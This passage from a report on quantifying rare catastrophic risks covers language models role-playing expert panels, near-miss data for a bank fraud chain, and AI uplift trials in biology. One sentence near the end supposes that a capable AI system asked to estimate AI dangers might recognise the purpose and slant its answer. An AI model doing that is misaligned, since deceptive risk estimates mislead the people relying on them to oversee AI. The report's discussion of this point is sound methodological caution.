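SaferAI found it impractical to put all nine scenarios to human experts, because a single scenario required fifty estimates from each person. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the role of five different cybersecurity specialists. They tested the model on the ransomware scenario that the human experts had estimated. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

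These differences compound. If the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 1/37 as large. In the study, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

The model's narrow ranges caused another error. In two of the nine scenarios, giving attackers the AI systems of 2025 appeared to lower the risk. This was partly because the model predicted that such tools would hinder skilled attackers. But it also replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even if the median stays the same. With a lognormal distribution, for instance, reducing $\sigma$ from 1.5 to 0.5 cuts the mean by 63%.

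Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more thoroughly, using the Delphi method with panels of five simulated experts. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study.) Since nobody knows the true answers to the questions that matter here, they first used questions with known answers. Each panel was given the success rates of various AI systems on a set of hacking tasks, with one result left out, and had to predict the missing result. On three such sets, the predictions of the two leading models had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the average of the other results. Without the names of the AI systems and tests, the predictions were almost useless, so the models were drawing on knowledge about them.

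This is good evidence that language models can fill a gap in a table of similar results. Estimating a catastrophe is harder because there are no similar results to work from, so Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies with human experts. On SaferAI's malware question, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human groups, Group A, by 5.0 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so a model's agreement with one of them is weak support for its estimates.

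In the third study, on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, the models' estimates were close to the experts' for the near future but differed more for later dates. Under strong warming, the two models' central estimates for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

The simulated experts also agreed too readily. Estimates from five roles played by one model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before they saw a summary and by 0.5 afterwards. When different models played the same role, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. On the questions with known answers, the ranges that panelists called plausible contained the truth in only 39% to 80% of cases. A panel of five roles on one model is best counted as a single expert who underestimates its own uncertainty. It is better to run several models and report the answers they give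 before seeing the summary.

The best argument for panels of simulated experts is that an analyst can repeat them in an afternoon. Both models gave oddly low figures for ransom payments. In their written reasoning, most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average payment of USD 550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human experts'. A bank could test its questions this way before taking up its managers' time.

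Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to ask AI systems to estimate the dangers of systems built in the same way. A blind spot shared by the systems would not show up as disagreement between their estimates, and a more capable system might recognise why it is being asked and slant its answer. Human experts should estimate at least the factors that most affect the total.

### What can replace loss data

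Near misses are the most direct substitute for loss records, because failed attempts also help in estimating each step in the chain. Suppose 20 banks pool three years of records and find 40 attempts at the voice fraud, none of which caused a loss. In eight of them a clerk believed the caller, and in two of those the second approver did too. The automatic limits stopped both payments.

If the experts' answer for each step counts as ten imaginary observations, as in the Dirichlet process example, the new estimate for the clerk is $(4+8)/(10+40) = 24\%$.

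| Step | Experts alone | Real attempts | Real successes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk believes the caller | 40% | 40 | 8 | 24% |
| Second approver deceived | 30% | 8 | 2 | 28% |
| Payment passes the limits | 20% | 2 | 0 | 17% |
| Money gone before recall | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If the chance of an attempt stays at 60%, which fits the record of 40 attempts in 60 bank-years, the total annual probability falls from 0.72% to 0.33%, or about once in 300 years. There is less evidence for the later steps in the chain, and the estimates for the last two are still almost entirely expert opinion. The remaining uncertainty is in those two steps, and a bank could reduce it by testing its limits and recall procedure with staged payments.

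Incident data are scarce for AI risks. Jackson and colleagues find that near misses are poorly documented and that incident databases rarely record whether an AI system contributed. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims often hide their own failures too. Once most criminals use AI routinely, researchers will also lose the comparison group of attacks carried out without AI.

Partial events and events elsewhere can help planners estimate a scenario's consequences even when they provide little evidence of its frequency. The 2026 register draws on the 2025 power failure across Spain and Portugal for its national blackout scenario, and on the CrowdStrike outage for a new entry on digital failure. Both events gave planners examples of how one failure spreads to other services, though neither was a British worst case.

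When a risk has almost no loss records, experts can start from a comparable risk that does. For AI-assisted ransomware, SaferAI's researchers began with the ransomware of recent years and asked how much AI would change each factor, rather than asking directly how much damage it will do. This keeps the experts' answers tied to something measured. The comparison is less reliable the less alike the two risks are, and the experts also have to judge how alike they are.

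Researchers can also measure a single step of a scenario by experiment. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the overall risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. One step in that reasoning is whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work. The research group Active Site tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that access to AI made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

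*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters predicted the results of a trial of AI's effect on wet lab skill better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also predicted that this risk would double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. If all of the risk passed through the step that the trial measured, it would rise fivefold. It would double if about a quarter of it did.

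That conversion is again a judgement that no trial can supply. A trial also measures only the AI systems available at the time, and this one tested systems from mid-2025. Anyone who uses its result in a chain of steps should record the date next to the figure and repeat the test when much better systems appear.
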